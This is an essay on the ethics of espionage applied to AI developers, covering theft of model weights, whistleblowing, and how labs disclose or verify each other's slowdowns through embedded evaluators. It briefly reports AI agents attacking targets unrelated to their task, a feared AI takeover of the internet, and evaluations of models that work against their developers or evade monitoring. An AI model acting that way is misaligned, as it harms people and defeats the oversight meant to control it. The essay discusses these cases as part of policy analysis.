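Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, defends spying only to protect fundamental moral rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need for a flourishing life. The spying must also be necessary, likely to work, proportionate and aimed at legitimate targets. She thinks spying that meets these conditions is a duty. Suppose a government chooses not to gather intelligence about a region, knowing that its drone operators will kill civilians there as a result. In Fabre's view, the government wrongs both the civilians and the operators, whom it leaves to kill innocent people.

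Fabre's book *Spying through a Glass Darkly* extends this duty even to an aggressor, which should spy on a target if doing so might reveal that the target is civilian. A state planning to sabotage a rival's data centre would therefore have to find out whether hospitals depended on it, even if the sabotage was unjust.

Spies usually have to lie, which is partly why Immanuel Kant called spying an "infernal art". Kant also feared that states would carry the habit from war into peacetime and destroy the trust that peace requires. Fabre replies that people who threaten the rights of others lose their own right not to be deceived. Her argument covers a commander planning an attack, but an undercover agent may also have to deceive the commander's family. She now accepts that the agent may deceive them deliberately, because a relative who discovered the truth could expose him. An agent inside an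 AI lab would have the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the colleagues he lied to would have no say in the plans he was investigating.

Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, adapts six tests from the ethics of war:

- Just cause: the threat is serious enough to justify the harm that the spying may do.
- Authority: a legitimate body that represents the community has approved it.
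- Intention: the spies use their methods for the stated purpose, and not for some political or economic one.
- Proportionality: the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm.
- Last resort: the spies try less harmful methods first.
- Discrimination: they distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

Bellaby applies the tests to every operation, because intelligence agencies work continuously and have no equivalent of a declaration of war. An agency often doesn't know whether someone is a threat until it has looked, so he would let it start with mild methods and use harsher ones only if the results justify them.

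Seumas Miller objects in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021) that the principle of last resort suits war much better than intelligence, because a government needs intelligence early to decide whether it has to do anything more harmful. Miller and Bellaby disagree less than it seems, since Bellaby ranks methods of spying and does not ask governments to stay ignorant until everything else has failed. Miller also proposes a principle of reciprocity for espionage, under which a state's own spying affects what its rivals may do in return.

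Other critics worry about the people agencies recruit. In *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer*, Ron Dudai accepts that using informants can be right but examines how it harms a whole community, as neighbours stop trusting each other and rebels take revenge on informants' families. In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) concedes that mass recruitment is unjustifiable if it does this much harm. She also argues that an agency should use a listening device instead of a human source if both would work equally well, because the source risks far more, as the CIA's losses in China showed.

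The reviewer of *Spying through a Glass Darkly* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts much of Fabre's argument but doubts that real agencies will respect its limits. Years of lying and manipulation may corrupt spies, and governments often invoke national security to hide embarrassment or wrongdoing. These risks are a good reason for outside supervision but a weaker reason to give up spying altogether, since a government that knows less about its rivals may make worse mistakes.

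### Spying to find out how close a rival is

Suppose an agency suspects that a foreign lab is close to building a model that the lab's staff could not control. Preventing a disaster that could kill people in many countries is a just cause. The agency should still begin by reading what is public and having its government ask the rival about the model. Asking a specific question takes little effort, and an evasive answer is some evidence that the suspicion is right. But the rival has reasons to lie, so the agency needn't stop investigating if the answer is reassuring.

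It could then move from satellite images to intercepted messages, and only after that to human sources. Fabre thinks intrusive spying on a target requires prior evidence of wrongdoing, which could come from public material, an ally or an informant. A general fear of China or the United States would not be enough.

Authority is easier to establish here than in the other cases, because most states have agencies with a legal mandate to spy. But Bellaby argues that ministers, legislators and judges have all supervised these agencies badly, partly because secrecy leads them to adopt the agencies' way of thinking. He would give the job to independent experts who could review operations in advance and publish evidence of abuse.

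Fabre's argument doesn't depend on which state is spying. If Chinese officials had good evidence that an American lab was about to lose control of a model, they could justify spying on the lab for the same reasons American officials would give for spying on a Chinese lab. Fabre also thinks states may spy to check that others are keeping a treaty, and this would apply to an agreement to limit AI.

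Because the lab may mistake the agency for a thief, the agency should take only what it needs. If it reads the safety test results and leaves the weights alone, its government can at least say truthfully that it copied nothing.

### Stealing the rival's system

Fabre would let the victim of an unjust aggressor steal a private arms company's research if the company's help is winning the aggressor the war. A state that expects a rival to dominate it with superintelligence could make a similar argument. The atomic spy Ted Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

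The argument depends on which danger the thief wants to prevent. If the danger is domination by one country, a second copy of the system might restore a balance. If it is loss of human control over the system, a second copy creates another place where this can happen, probably among engineers who understand the model less well than its builders. A state that says a model is too dangerous for anyone to run contradicts itself if it steals the model to run it.

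Theft is also seldom necessary, because a state that knows what the system can do can usually prepare its defences or warn others without a copy of it. The strongest case for an exception is a model that finds security flaws, since the state might need to run it to find out which of its own computers are vulnerable.

Motives are harder to separate when the target is model weights, because stolen weights are worth a great deal of money. Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, distinguishes spying that informs a government from spying that gives its companies an advantage. The second kind always makes someone else lose, and the loss spreads to innocent workers, suppliers and customers. Fabre agrees that states may not steal for commercial advantage. International law permits some kinds of spying between states, but many countries punish the theft of trade secrets, and an American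 court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years for economic espionage, according to Just Security.

### A company that spies for safety

A company might say that it broke into a competitor's network because it feared the competitor was about to release something dangerous. Nobody has authorised the company to protect the public in this way. Fabre does not think a lack of authorisation is enough to make spying wrong, and gives the example of Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist at Siemens. In November 1939 he gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military electronics. No government or movement had asked him to, yet he seems to have been right to do it.

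Mayer's position was very different from the company's. He gave his information to a government fighting the regime he feared, and he could not realistically have complained to a German regulator. An American lab can go to regulators, prosecutors, legislators or the press. It also competes with the firm it is spying on and would profit from what it found.

Bellaby's rule for judging proportionality helps with such mixed motives, because he counts every harm but only the benefits that serve the just cause. The company therefore can't count the months of research it saves by reading its competitor's files. It could also ask whether it would still want the information if the files went straight to a regulator and none of its engineers or salespeople saw them, because if it wouldn't, safety is not its main reason.

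The company should also have asked the competitor. It could send a precise question, such as whether anyone reviews what a certain model does overnight, and say that it will go to the authorities if it gets no answer. A refusal is a reason to go to the authorities but not to break in, because competitors often have innocent reasons to refuse, including competition law.

A company might still have a moral case for spying if a catastrophe were days away and every authority had ignored the threat. But it would be a poor judge of this, because a company that fears losing a race will easily believe that the leader is reckless. If it was wrong and the competitor caught it, labs would become much less willing to share safety information with each other. Testing the competitor's public models carries none of these risks.

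### Acting on a leak

A company or government might receive plans that it did nothing to obtain. Fabre tentatively holds that a state may use such information even if someone else obtained it by terrible means. In her example, an ally sexually blackmails an official and learns that his country is about to invade a neighbour. She thinks a state whose own agents would refuse to use blackmail may still act on the information, provided it can corroborate it.

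Her example involves an imminent invasion, so it does little to justify a lab's use of a competitor's leaked launch schedule. The lab would be using the leak to make money, and it could be breaking trade-secret law if it knew that someone had stolen the schedule. Using the schedule would also encourage more theft, because people steal documents partly in the hope that somebody will use them.

Journalists have more freedom to use leaked material. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. A competitor that published a leaked safety report could make a similar argument, but not if it had also used the report to improve its own product.

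How carefully a recipient must check a leak depends on how it plans to use the information. Fabre distinguishes what is justified by the facts from what is justified by the evidence someone has at the time. A lab that hears that a rival's new model can evade monitoring could test its own monitors immediately, because little is lost if the rumour is false. It would need much better evidence before accusing the rival publicly, and even stronger evidence before weakening its own safeguards to keep up. Asking the rival is often the quickest check, although this can expose the source.

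A recipient that finds good evidence of serious danger should normally warn someone who can act on it. A 2015 directive already requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, when the agencies learn that someone means to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them. American officials said they had given such warnings to two rivals, to Iran before the bombing in Kerman in January 2024 and to Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail a few days before the Moscow attack.

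The directive allows exceptions, for example to protect a source. In Fabre's account, the British let German submarines sink some Allied ships so that Germany wouldn't realise they had broken its Enigma code. She thinks the secret saved enough lives to make this defensible. A lab that kept quiet about a competitor's dangerous model to protect its informant would need a similar reason, and wanting more news of the competitor's products would not be one.

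### What may an employee reveal?

Many leaks come from employees, who have promised to keep their company's secrets. Bellaby argues that when a secret activity threatens people, there is just cause to reveal it. His example is the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which he thinks had no just cause. The argument applies even more clearly to a private company, whose secrets mostly protect its profits.

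An employee who learns of a dangerous plan can therefore claim a right to report it, but the tests limit how she does so. She should normally try her managers first, unless they are likely to punish her or destroy the evidence. She should describe the danger without giving details that would help someone cause it, so a report that a model helps with nerve agents should leave out the model's answers. It is better to tell a regulator than a competitor, because a competitor could use the information to catch up.

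California's SB 53 turns part of this claim into law. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee who reports a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

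The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer who works on training finds out that her company plans to let an unreleased model run experiments unsupervised. A colleague on the safety team could report this under SB 53, but the engineer might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably suspected a breach of the law, including a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. Neither law would clearly protect her if she took the plan to a newspaper.

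Federal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a reckless plan may be legal. Employees can also report securities fraud, and will have stronger protection for doing so once their companies go public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if no law had been broken. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal the technology.

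Some employees have simply spoken out. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right. Within days, lawmakers from both parties called for new rules, according to The Straits Times. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) recounts that leading Democrats demanded restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies. Public statements like Coxon's can win attention without revealing confidential plans, but outsiders have no documents to check them against.

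### Researchers under suspicion

Efforts to catch spies can harm innocent people, and in American AI, researchers born in China are the most likely to be harmed. For example, the US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage. But MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that only 19 of the 77 cases it could identify included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. Of the 148 people charged, 40 had been convicted and 130 were of Chinese heritage.

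The share of Chinese defendants is weak evidence of bias, because the programme was about China. The low number of convictions partly reflects unfinished cases and defendants who were abroad. The failed prosecutions are more troubling. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had falsely implicated Hu as a Chinese military operative, the Knoxville News Sentinel reported.

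When the department ended the programme, the official in charge said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that they had. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, though those who felt afraid may have been more likely to answer. Even so, most leading Chinese AI researchers seem to have stayed. A Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese researchers found 87 still in the United States six years later, according to 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*.

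Calls to limit hiring by nationality increased in 2026. After the FBI arrested the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, the investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey, the head of the weapons maker Anduril, urged the industry to focus on hiring American citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026). Coxon, who believes China already has spies in the labs, has suggested hiring rules like the aerospace industry's.

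The government briefly imposed something close to this. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone and barred its own foreign staff from them. The department withdrew the demand on 30 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether.

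The security case for such limits is serious. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Two Republican senators cited it in June when they asked the government to restrict Chinese access to the national laboratories, which Chinese nationals visited more than 5,000 times in a year, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). A loyal researcher in California may have parents in China whom officials can threaten. The Business Times reports that Beijing already makes some AI executives' spouses and children ask permission to travel abroad. A single successful thief could erase much of the United States' lead.

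But nationality is a poor way to find that thief. Suppose the leading labs employ 2,000 Chinese citizens and ten of them are spies (both numbers are invented). Dismissing them all would remove the ten, but it would also punish 1,990 innocent people and miss every spy of another nationality. Ted Hall was born in New York, and Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen. Even the aerospace rules would probably have admitted the engineer arrested at OpenAI, because he had a green card and those rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

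Bellaby's tests also count against a ban. Under them, a person is a legitimate target only because of something he has done or a position he holds, so being born in Shanghai does not make him one. Bellaby lists the excessive targeting of minorities among the harms of intelligence work. A ban would have a practical drawback too. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated in April that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American, and called foreign recruits a strategic asset.

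In their article about the Commerce Department's letter, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) recommend vetting people according to the sensitivity of their access. A lab could apply the same checks to everyone who can copy model weights, wherever they were born, and look for undisclosed second jobs like the one held by the Google engineer Linwei Ding. It could reasonably ask whether a foreign government has power over someone's relatives, as American officials already ask applicants for security clearances, including those born in the United States. The answer might keep a few people out of the most sensitive jobs through no fault of their own. A lab that excludes them owes them other work, a chance to challenge the decision, and help if their families come under pressure.

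## What do rival developers disclose to each other, and does it reassure them?

A company has less reason to spy on a rival that discloses what the company wants to know. Frontier developers already publish safety policies, test results and some findings by outside evaluators, and their competitors read them. Most of this material concerns models that customers can already use, and very little of it would show one company that another had slowed down.

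### The assurance argument

Suppose two developers would each like to spend an extra three months on safety, but only if the other does the same. The worst outcome for either is to slow down alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer wants to rush ahead if the other slows down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do best by rushing ahead whatever the other did. The main obstacle is therefore doubt about what the other will do, which credible information can reduce.

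Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating and lose little if others don't cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely when cheating brings only a small advantage and everyone suffers if nobody cooperates. Disclosure mainly builds trust, but it can also limit losses, because a company that quickly learns its rival is still racing can speed up again.

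A disclosure is reassuring only if a racing company would find it hard to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is 50% sure its rival is holding back, and will hold back too if it becomes at least 70% sure. The rival then announces a slowdown. A company that had really slowed would announce it 90% of the time, but one that hadn't might still do so 80% of the time, because the announcement is easy to make and pleases the public. The listener's confidence rises only to 53%. If the news came instead from an evaluator who would confirm 90% of real slowdowns and 30% of sham ones, confidence would rise to 75%, and the company would hold back.

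Both companies need this evidence. If only one discloses, the secretive one can watch the other slow down and give nothing in return. Supporters of transparency therefore want a norm that all developers disclose. Once that norm exists, developers can also treat a rival's silence as a warning sign.

The argument fails for a developer that would race no matter what its rivals did, perhaps because it expects even a short lead to be very valuable. An honest disclosure from that developer would confirm its rivals' fears.

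### Bostrom's warning about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, examined the downsides of disclosure in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thinks sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety and still finish first. If published methods had helped its rivals get within a month of it, the developer would lose the race by spending those six months on safety.

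Bostrom is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals. His warning is therefore compatible with the assurance argument, provided that companies disclose what they are doing but not how they are doing it. For example, a company can say it has postponed its next training run until January without revealing anything that would help a rival build a model.

That claim is harder to prove. The obvious evidence would be records of what the company's chips were doing, but *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute and training among the things Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Sharing safety research can also do harm. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work, but it also made chatbots much more useful.

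### What developers disclose now

The leading American developers publish safety policies, some with clauses about competitors, and a report on each major new model. The report describes the model's abilities, the dangers the company tested for and the safeguards it added. It normally comes out with the model, so rivals learn how careful the company was some time after it made the important decisions.

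Outsiders have checked a few of these reports. The non-profit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's account of how its models might automate AI research. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see, so a competitor can at least tell which ones it has to take on trust.

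California's SB 53 makes some disclosure compulsory. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is the kind of information a worried competitor would most like to have, but it goes to the state and not to other companies. The law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for companies of this size.

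Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They also publish summaries if these are needed to reduce serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the companies whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter.

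In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the purpose of these laws as giving the public and scientists a better view of risks, so that governments could later write more precise rules. Legislators did not write them to reassure competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois for the reasons Amodei gives. By June 2026, he thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

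Mowshowitz doubts that required reports can reveal much about an unwilling company. In his reply to Amodei's second essay, he says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it really uses. A rival reading that framework would learn the minimum that Anthropic was prepared to promise.

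Companies also share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a trick that defeats its safeguards, for example, it can warn the others without revealing when its next model will be ready.

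In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, an exercise OpenAI described as the first of its kind. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* summarises the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

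Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and either could have embarrassed the other with its findings. Praise is also more believable when it comes from a competitor. But they tested only models that were already public, and Anthropic's tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of service. The testing depended on permission that either company could withdraw.

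| Disclosure | Who receives it | Who checks it | What a rival learns about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and model reports | Everyone | Mostly the developer, with some outside reviews | Little before a release |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | The state | Nothing directly |
| Reports under the EU code | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Only what a published summary contains |
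| Frontier Model Forum exchanges | Member companies | Nobody outside the forum | Threats and weaknesses, not schedules |
| The 2025 mutual tests | The two companies, then everyone | The competitor that ran the tests | How released models behave |

### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. It gives two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

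He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
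3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

The steps closely follow the assurance argument. Amodei calls the evaluators the "key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down, because a company could make a promise under the second step with more confidence if people inside its rivals' offices were checking that the rivals kept theirs. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei also warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more than their lead over China.

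His competitors replied within hours. Berkowitz records that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to give evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work.

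Company heads can easily agree in a post to slow down, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. A company that followed Musk's version could train its next model at full speed and still claim to be taking part in the slowdown.

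Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. If safety was the real reason, this was a costlier signal than a post. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted rules that favoured themselves.

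Other critics asked why the leader should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed limits on everyone. A slowdown could preserve that lead, but an offer of restraint is also more credible from a leader because it has something to lose.

### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Two days after the essay appeared, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he promised that the government would not limit AI development, saying "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

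Later that day Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
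- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

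Under the four commitments in the companies' voluntary accord, each company's auditors report to its own board, and no company has a right to see another's results. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and Musk called it "grading each other's homework" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), but neither description fits the commitments.

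The accord also sets no limit on speed. A company could put all four layers in place while training models faster than ever. The layers might even help it go faster, because good monitoring makes it safer to hand research over to AI systems. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that the companies agreed to less than they had publicly demanded that month, and that each already had controls of this kind. The accord's main value to a worried rival is probably the commitment to outside evaluators, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to carry out.

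### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms of METR's access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Of the four organisations, Apollo has published the most detail about its work there.

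| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with offices and company computers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legal advice or, normally, model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on four claims |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
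| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories agreed beforehand; METR can object in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

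METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to more people.

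Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says that it falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Anthropic looks less open if METR is left out of the comparison. It gives evaluators three tiers of access, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes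 money by helping businesses use AI, so a rival would probably trust its findings less than METR's.

Outsiders who are given access to a developer's material may still not understand it. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three reviewers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

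The rules on staff conversations could matter most to a competitor. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers have brought forward a training run. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A competitor would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and might imagine something worse than the truth.

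### Can one company see another slow down?

The four evaluators at OpenAI are mostly studying other questions, and could find serious problems without learning whether the company was ahead of schedule. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, that Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and that Goodfire will help debug models during training.

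METR's team at Anthropic is better placed, since it could presumably see whether a training run had started. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". METR works inside both companies, but Anthropic has walled off the team, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. OpenAI, like everyone else, will have to wait for METR's published reports.

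Anthropic's delays show how much a rival still has to take on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders would know that the company had really postponed training its next model from November to January. They never saw the original date and won't see when training begins.

The same blog also provides the best evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect the model from theft. A competitor can probably believe this, because a false prospectus can bring penalties, but still can't tell how much the delay mattered. The run could have been about to start or waiting for chips anyway.

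Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This promise is even harder for outsiders to observe. It exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides what counts. A study of why a model makes mistakes could be classed as safety research or as work on improving models. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said the wait could grow. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add a total of 84 days.

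A cancelled release is much easier to see. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back Astra 6.1 because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests. Customers and competitors could confirm that the model was not released. This was good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, but weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the company could keep using the model or train its successor. If everyone adopted Musk's version of pacing, rivals would see fewer releases and know less about what each company had.

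A simple fix would be for evaluators to regularly publish a short statement on whether a declared pause had held, without revealing the AI model's size, the method or the planned release date. None of the agreements announced so far is known to require such statements. Rivals would learn of a breach sooner, which makes restraint easier to sustain in some models of AI races, but each company would first have to define its pause clearly enough for an outsider to tell when it had been broken.

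### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post that came much closer to being a record of the company's progress. It showed how well successive base models had predicted OpenAI's own code. (A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

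The measure is called loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities, so better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 4 and 2 in these cases. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely answers.

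Each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before. Early research found that each increase cut loss by roughly 11%. At that rate, a loss of 1 would fall to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70.

OpenAI's record did not follow this pattern. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

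This means a competitor no longer has to guess OpenAI's rate of progress from the models on sale. A competitor that had feared even faster progress may be relieved. But one that had expected the usual slowdown now knows that OpenAI is speeding up and that some way of beating the trend exists, and it may assign more researchers to finding it. OpenAI could therefore set off the kind of catching up that Bostrom feared, even if it doesn't publish the method.

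The record also leaves out what the competitor would need to feel reassured. The graph covers pretraining but not the later training that turns a base model into a useful agent. Other companies can't repeat the test because OpenAI's code is private. And the record describes what OpenAI has achieved, but a rival considering a pause mainly wants to know what OpenAI will do next.

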